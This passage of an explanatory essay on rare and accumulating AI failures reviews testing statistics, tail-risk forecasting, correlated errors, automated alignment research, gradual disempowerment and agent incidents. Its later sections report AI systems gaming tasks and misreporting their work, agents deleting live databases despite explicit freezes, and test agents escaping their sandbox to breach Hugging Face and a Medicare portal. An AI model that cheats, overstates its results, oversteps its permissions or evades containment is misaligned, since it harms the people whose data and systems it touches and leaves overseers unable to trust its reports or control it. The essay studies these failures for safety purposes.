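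He told Filan five years later that dangerous inputs may exist and still be very hard to find. An AI might misbehave only when it is sure that nobody is watching. He suggested making the opponent's job easier by letting it inspect the AI's internal workings or alter them directly. If altering a few artificial neurons produces a bad action, the developer has a warning without finding the input that would trigger it. But almost any action is right in some situation, and after the tampering it may be unclear what situation the AI was responding to.

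Christiano doesn't expect developers to prevent every failure in the worst case. It may be impossible to rule out that an AI will act erratically when it meets something new. He is more hopeful about ruling out an AI that stays competent while pursuing an unintended goal. Such an AI needs its intelligence to do harm, and training develops that intelligence only if the AI uses it, so traces of the problem might be visible inside the model during ordinary work.

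Work on the low-stakes problem still matters when an AI could cause a catastrophe, because both situations require judging what the AI proposes to do. A human judge may be good enough for a weak AI, but a powerful AI could take a catastrophic action that looks harmless. Christiano concluded that the judge would have to be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system being trained.

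### What a clean test record proves

Testing is the obvious way to check for rare failures, and simple probability limits what it can show. Suppose an AI fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

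For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below one in a million requires about 3 million failure-free trials. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

Even that rate may be too high for a widely used system. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that an AI with a one-in-a-million chance of answering a request harmfully will average one harmful answer a day if it handles a million requests a day. That may be tolerable if the answers are only embarrassing, but if the failure is a catastrophe in Christiano's sense, the AI would probably cause one within a week.

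The 3/n rule also applies only if the trials resemble real use. Testing a model on three million copies of the same easy question reveals very little about its failure rate on other tasks, and a model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave better in tests.

### An experiment in adversarial training

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued short excerpts from fan fiction by one sentence, and a "catastrophe" was any new sentence in which a character was injured. A second model, the classifier, scored each sentence for injury and blocked the risky ones, so the system failed whenever the classifier missed an injury.

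The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 excerpts that contractors had labelled. Contractors then attacked it in three rounds, looking for injuries it would miss. In the first round, they wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased such examples to produce another 12,514. In the third, contractors produced 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier, replacing ordinary examples with the new ones to keep the total the same.

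| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a miss, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The attacks became about twice as hard, and the remaining misses were less blatant. But 26 minutes is not much protection against a determined attacker, and the miss rate on ordinary excerpts did not change.

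That rate was already low because Ziegler and colleagues had made the classifier very strict. It blocked any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, and so rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Human raters still found the remaining sentences almost as good as unfiltered ones. A story generator can simply try another sentence, so the strictness did little harm to its output. The same strictness would be a bigger problem for an agent with only one useful course of action.

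The test was also too small to reveal much improvement. Even if the final classifier had missed none of the 2,447 injuries, the 3/n rule would only have bounded its miss rate at about 1 in 800. Establishing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million injuries with no misses. Only 2.4% of the test excerpts contained an injury, so the contractors would have had to label more than 120 million excerpts. Because very low rates are hard to measure, Ziegler and colleagues also measured the time needed to find a failure.

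### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Since 2025, several groups have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from far fewer tests. One approach measures the probability of failure on each request instead of recording only a pass or fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one test might comply once in 10,000 attempts, and this probability varies between requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured it for each request in a small sample and used the highest values to predict the highest probability in a much larger sample.

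They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. Under fairly general conditions these points should lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers. In terms of the original probabilities, the logarithm of the highest one shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. With invented figures, and a factor of two-thirds, the forecast looks like this:

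| Requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They had similar success forecasting how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

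A tenfold error can be tolerable when deciding which weakness to fix first, but it is more serious for an owner whose threshold is one in a million, because the forecast and the true risk may fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Most of the misuse forecasts also estimated the probability of one particular harmful text, since measuring every harmful answer takes far more resources.

Angell and colleagues address that problem one request at a time. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

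Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed to estimate how often a model responds harmfully. The researchers build an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a harmful direction. They collect answers from this version, then weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Testing the original directly with 500 answers would probably find no harmful ones. Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

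These estimates depended heavily on how a request was worded. In one case, a paraphrase raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will be safe when someone makes the same request in other words. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models giving single answers.

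*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events in models that outsiders can reach only through prompts and answers. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so the program needs to explore only one step at a time. If one prompt in ten passes the first level of severity, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, then passing six levels has a probability of one in a million. With as few as 200 tests, the method estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. Such answers waste computing power but are not catastrophic, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their artificial prompts do not reveal rates in real use.

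All three methods get around the 3/n rule by adding assumptions. Jones and colleagues assume that the worst cases continue the trend of the slightly less bad ones. Angell and colleagues need an unsafe model that fails in the same ways as the original, and Eshra and colleagues need milder failures that lead towards the severe one. These assumptions seem reasonable for a chatbot that sometimes fails to refuse. They are much less safe for an agent that behaves perfectly until it has a chance to do something irreversible, because such an agent would leave no trend to extend.

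Testing models on real conversations solves part of the problem of unrealistic tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations from an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 types of misbehaviour. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, though they did better for behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

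The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might fix. They also set the threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. That is useful for common problems but 30 times higher than one in a million, and they still recommend stress tests for the rarest and worst cases.

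### Is the low-stakes problem already solved?

One reply to Christiano is that existing techniques have now largely solved the low-stakes problem. Its proponent concedes that edge cases rule out anything like a formal proof, but argues that the worrying scenarios now mostly involve deceptive AI making abrupt, irreversible changes. If so, researchers could leave everyday alignment to ordinary product development and concentrate on preventing catastrophes.

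The ChatGPT results are some evidence against this. ChatGPT is among the settings best suited to learning from live data, yet calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was still present in GPT-5.4. But 35 cases in 100,000 replies is a low rate, and the low-stakes goal can be met despite errors as long as their total harm stays small. The figures also exclude business customers and Codex, OpenAI's programming product, where agents have more opportunity to cause damage.

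Low stakes do not guarantee a good objective, which is a harder problem for the reply. Christiano told Filan that current methods suit tasks whose results people can evaluate, and that he was trying to extend that range in his own research. If people reward answers that merely look right, retraining will make the AI better at producing them, however often it happens. The reply is therefore most convincing for work that someone can check easily, such as drafting emails, and least convincing for work that nobody fully understands. Christiano thinks that in such work a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small steps, even though no single decision was high-stakes.

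## Can many small errors add up to a catastrophe?

Small errors can add up to a catastrophe if they share a cause, if nobody can detect them, or if they gradually take control of decisions away from people. If a company decides where to spend its alignment effort by ranking its AI's tasks according to the worst single error possible in each, it would miss tasks whose errors are harmless individually but dangerous together.

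### Errors that share a cause

Suppose five tests indicate that an AI is safe, and each test is wrong 10% of the time. If one sound test is enough to support the conclusion, the conclusion fails only when all five are wrong. The chance of that depends on how the errors are related:

| Relation between the errors | Chance that all five tests are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100,000 |
| A tenth of each test's errors come from a flaw common to all five | about 1 in 100 |
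| The tests always fail together | 1 in 10 |

In the middle row, the shared flaw causes few of the errors but makes a joint failure a thousand times as likely. The relation also affects which decisions the tests can justify. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 is low enough if the possible loss is at most 99,999 times the gain. At a rate of 1 in 10, the limit falls to nine times the gain.

Asking more AI models for their opinion doesn't help much if they make the same errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. If n estimates have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry as much information as this number of independent estimates:

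n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Thirty estimates are worth 1.65 independent ones, and even a million would be worth only about 1.7. Some of the correlation between the models' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

Voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

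Using models from several companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models had more errors in common when they shared a developer or underlying architecture. But more accurate models also had more errors in common, so the problem may grow as models improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider.

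Diversity helped more in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on astrophysics papers containing planted errors. Systems with similar detection rates found visibly different sets of errors, so several reviewers together would catch more errors than one alone. A reviewer's warning is useful if someone can confirm it, even when every other reviewer missed the problem. For 98.4% of the questions on the Colombian law test, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which answer was right. Extra reviewers are therefore most valuable where people can check what they find.

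### How random and systematic errors accumulate

The division of error into bias (the consistent part) and variance (the scatter between runs) helps predict how small errors add up. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 invoices, each wrong by about $10 in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, and the company's total is typically off by $10 × √10,000, or $1,000. If the agent instead overcharges every customer by $1, the total is off by $10,000. (These figures are invented.)

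Random errors cancel only when one can make up for another. A patient who receives too much of a drug is not helped when another patient receives too little. If every error does harm, the total harm grows with the number of errors, whether they are random or systematic.

Hägele and colleagues tested how much averaging reduces bias and variance. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions, then averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works better for questions than for actions, because an agent can't make a payment 32 times and average the results. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and that real actions are often irreversible.

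Making models more capable may not solve the problem either. In the Qwen3 family of open models, larger models made fewer errors overall. Variance, the random part of the error, became a smaller share of the total on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. This share can rise even when random error falls. For example, if total error falls from 10 to 5 and the random part falls from 4 to 3, the random share rises from 40% to 60%.

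Hägele and colleagues also compared a model's attempts at the same question and found that its errors were more random when it happened to reason for longer than usual, although its accuracy was about the same. Most models' errors became slightly less random when they were given a larger reasoning budget, so long reasoning may be partly a result of difficulty and not only a cause of inconsistency.

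These experiments used tasks with clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training goals were reasonably well specified for them. They worry that where developers specify the goal badly, the resulting bias will cause most of the remaining errors as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. Their results are therefore least reassuring about work that nobody knows how to score.

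### Delegating alignment research

A leading proposal for aligning AI far more capable than people is to delegate much of alignment research to AI agents. Most of the tasks look minor. An agent that misreads one experiment may waste a week of work. But the experiments together inform a decision to deploy a more capable AI, and that decision could be impossible to reverse.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this plan could end in catastrophe even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They describe a series of agents in which each generation helps to align the next. The research produces an overall estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate could take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument,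 supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

Two parts of this work are especially hard to check. The first is judging what a test shows. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, measurements of its internal activity and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then decide how much these reveal about how the AI would behave in real use. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, so training agents to earn human approval would teach them the same flaws.

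Errors can also arise in combining the evidence. Suppose agents write ten papers that each support the conclusion that the next AI is safe, and all ten assume the same theory of how language models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading even though the agents reported every result correctly. An assessor who counts them as ten independent findings will be far too confident.

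Human researchers make both kinds of error, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. If reviewers can recognise 90 of 100 flaws, training could remove those 90, and the work would look perfect to the reviewers despite the other 10. AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one agent are likely to share blind spots, and together they could produce more research than people have time to read. Some of their arguments might be too hard for any human to follow.

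Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later work exposes it. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not be able to recover in the same way, because their mistake could come to light only when a misaligned AI is deployed.

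The number of generations also matters. Suppose each assessment has a 2% chance of approving a misaligned agent. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 18% if the errors are independent, but 2% if all ten assessments are right or wrong together. Shared causes of error reduce the risk across generations because a single wrong approval is enough to do the damage. They increase the risk within each assessment because several pieces of evidence must fail at once for a misaligned agent to be approved.

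Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for work that people can't judge reliably. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over, which is hard to confirm. They could also break a difficult judgement into smaller, easier questions, but some of these would still require judgement, and existing methods don't include a way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

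The argument is a prediction about future research, and it depends on undetected errors mostly making AI look safer than it is. If mistakes made an AI look dangerous as often as they made it look safe, many would cause needless delay rather than the deployment of an unsafe one. Training agents to produce work that looks successful is a reason to expect more of the errors that make AI look safe.

### Work that looks better than it is

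In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reported that models often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He was drawing on his own experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On some kinds of very difficult task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

In one case, he asked an AI to build a set of questions that required several steps of reasoning. The first version gave away the answer to an intermediate step. When he asked to see some of the data, the AI presented a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem, but it identified the flaw immediately once he asked whether there were any issues.

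Greenblatt found that a second copy of the AI could catch many problems but sometimes accepted unsound work because of a misleading write-up. This occasionally happened even when he told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs that cheated sometimes achieved less than honest runs but got better reviews. A developer who selected work by its reviews could therefore end up selecting for cheating.

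These are one researcher's impressions, based partly on what other users told him. He made no controlled comparison, and his use was unusual in that he often left agents to work alone for long periods on tasks that were hard to do or to check. He expects much less of this behaviour in ordinary programming where a person works closely with the AI. In many of his examples, he couldn't tell how much was misalignment and how much was lack of skill, and he doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work.

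Some company measurements suggest the same. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks can't be completed honestly, so these rates are probably much higher than in normal use.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. If he is right, progress on everyday work could make AI systems that do research seem more trustworthy without making their safety assessments much more reliable.

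### Automated research on measurable failures

AI agents have already done useful alignment work where researchers can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to reduce in small open models, including deception, caving to a user's mistaken beliefs, and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again.

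The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. For each problem, the researchers took the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring another. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the models' performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

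The agents reduced all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to a summary by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the original model in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

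Twenty-eight human researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven, but the humans had no chance to test and revise their proposals, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but this compares the agents' best method with the average human proposal. The agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

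In a separate test, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This test is closer to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because a weaker AI was helping to align a stronger one. But Sonnet still had a score to improve, which covered only the ten chosen problems.

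People had already made much of the difficult judgement when they selected the problems and benchmarks. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. A new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

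Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that approved its plans. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported as its best. The AI that approved the plans and the one that confirmed suspected cheating were both Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents they were checking, so the true rate could be higher if copies of a model miss the same kinds of cheating. The researchers also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

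### A gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control of important decisions without any AI making an error that its operator would recognise. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Workers earn most of the money consumers spend, and businesses compete for that money. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

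If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, this connection weakens. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't. Workers lose their power to strike, and they have less influence as consumers because they earn less. A government that raises most of its money by taxing AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the trend.

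Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people remain wealthy, perhaps through investments or government payments, but have less and less say in how the economy develops. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can no longer afford necessities. In both cases, each company's AI could be directly aligned with its operator, doing exactly what the company wanted, while the combined result was bad for society. Ranking tasks by their worst error would not reveal this problem, because the AI systems may not have made any errors.

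*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a highly capable AI. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some further event causes a collapse. For example, AI might spread false information, displace workers and help criminals attack computer systems, and each harm could make the others more difficult to repair.

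If this is right, the severity of an error depends on the condition of society when it happens. A power cut does limited damage if hospitals have working generators, banks have cash and people trust official advice, but it could do far more after years of cyberattacks and economic disruption. An analyst who studied only the power cut would underestimate the importance of the earlier events.

One reply is that people notice slow harm and have time to correct it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for describing feedback that worsens the danger but omitting feedback that would limit it. He points to English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and recent strikes over AI in creative industries. He also expects countries to follow different paths, because the European Union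 has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States.

These examples show that people resist, but not that resistance works. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also doesn't predict a smooth correction, because he thinks that AI could divide society into people who depend on it and people it has harmed, and that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict.

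Kulveit and colleagues also answer that people in the past kept some influence because economies and states still needed them. A strike works only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers. The reply is therefore strongest if people respond while their work is still valuable, and if countries that limit AI can keep up with those that don't. None of the three papers measures how quickly people are losing that leverage. A long fall in labour's share of income, combined with growing output and weaker public influence over policy, would be evidence for gradual disempowerment. Repeated cases of governments slowing or reversing the use of AI without falling behind their competitors would support Jedlička's criticism.

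## What are AI agents trusted with today, and what have their errors cost?

People lose influence over decisions only to the extent that they delegate them, and researchers can now measure part of that delegation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other firms use to build agents on its Claude models. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running code, opening a record or sending a message.

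Claude then scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy score is low when the agent seems to be following explicit instructions and high when it is working independently. Most calls were low-risk.

| Feature of the call | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Apparently irreversible | 0.8% |
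| Made by an agent with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person apparently involved in some way | 73% |
| Part of software engineering | nearly 50% |

The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible amount to about 8,000 in this sample. If people supervised these as often as other calls, nobody was involved in about 2,200 of them.

Irreversible actions aren't always severe; Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. It is also hard to judge from a single tool call whether someone could undo the action, because a backup may exist elsewhere.

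People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, fits the second explanation. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. That is a sensible way to supervise work that can be redone, but a user who interrupts an agent just after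 it deletes a database is too late to prevent the loss.

### The riskiest uses

Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. These are some of the clusters with high risk or high autonomy:

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code that leaks access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
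| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

The scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. A score of 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading can't be right for every trader, because the possible loss depends on how much money the agent controls.

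The method could miss the cases where an error would do the most harm. Anthropic sampled only its own customers, between late 2025 and early 2026. It looked at each call in isolation, so an agent that spread one harmful act over fifty harmless-looking calls might get a low score on each. It also left out clusters with too few customers, so if only two firms let an agent run a power station, they would not appear.

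Claude also made all the classifications. Staff who checked them found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably below 73%. Anthropic can't tell whether a trade was real or simulated, and it believes many of the riskiest clusters are security tests.

Anthropic cites two outside studies with similar findings for 2025. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by humans. Yang and colleagues found that productivity and learning tasks dominated usage data from the AI search company Perplexity.

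### How much protection approval gives

A person can be involved in an action without paying much attention to it. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese article on agents that went wrong, reports later figures from Anthropic showing that Claude Code users approved 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 testers in which it replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command.

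Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic classifier, which checks each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Expected loss depends heavily on these rates. For the agent whose mix-ups in live business systems cost $20 million a year, a reviewer who catches 99% of them cuts the loss to about $202,000. A reviewer who catches 13.6% cuts it to about $17.3 million, and a classifier that catches 89% cuts it to about $2.2 million.

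The testers may have been less careful than people whose own data was at risk, and Anthropic sells the classifier as part of its product. But Anthropic also found that unrequested actions at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database were more than twice as common under manual approval as under the classifier. This second comparison was not an experiment, and people who choose manual approval may do different work.

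### Deleted work

In autumn 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, he found a message from Claude admitting that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he recovered the files from Dropbox, so he lost little except time.

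*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a software developer's live database for a test one in July and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

In October an AI agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the backup system had failed but the raw footage survived. Recutting the season will take hundreds of people several months, and the broadcaster, TV4, has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

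It isn't clear that an AI deleted the TV show's edit. A Swedish newspaper's sources blamed an agent with access to the production server. TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

A backup offers little protection if an agent has permission to delete it too. In April 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups within seconds, according to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*.

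Some deletions are hard to explain as simple confusion. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had frozen all changes and told the agent eleven times not to make any. It erased the live database anyway, destroying more than 1,200 records, because it had judged that recreating the tables was the "cleanest" fix. In another case, an Amazon engineer asked an agent to fix a minor bug in a tool that tracks cloud spending. The agent chose to delete the live environment and rebuild it from scratch, and the tool went down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's Chinese regions.

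@IT argues that the Replit agent did not disobey out of malice but chose what looked best given its permissions and information. That may be true, but an agent can be misaligned without malice. Lemkin had said what he wanted, and the agent may have put a tidier repair ahead of it. Or it may have lost track of the instruction during a long session, which would be a failure of skill rather than alignment. One run isn't enough to tell which happened.

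### Agents that broke into other organisations' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, and some of their tasks were impossible to complete as intended. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got onto the internet and looked for the answers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

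Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of part of its systems, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face later rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its passwords and keys, but it cannot undo the copying. It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account of the breach. OpenAI also had to rebuild some of its own infrastructure and stopped all work on the research model.

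OpenAI had weeks of warning before the Hugging Face breach. On 8 May an agent in training was filling in a spreadsheet and couldn't open some linked files, so it tried to break through the barrier between it and the internet. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and one of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of the activity. An alarm on 27 June led staff to the test involved, but they decided it could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The events that led to the breach began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act as well as to notice.

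Another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, had entered an Australian government website on 19 June. When it couldn't get non-public data from one agency, it turned to the statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and got past the portal's controls. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal files and left a small test file on the server.

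OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or deleted anything. The non-public statistics were aggregated and contained no personal information, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the prime minister called the hack minor, though he also called it unacceptable.

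The delay was more serious. OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach internally and another 29 to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by writing to an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later. If the agent had deleted records instead of copying them, and Services Australia had kept its backups for 30 days, the backups would have expired before anyone knew they were needed.

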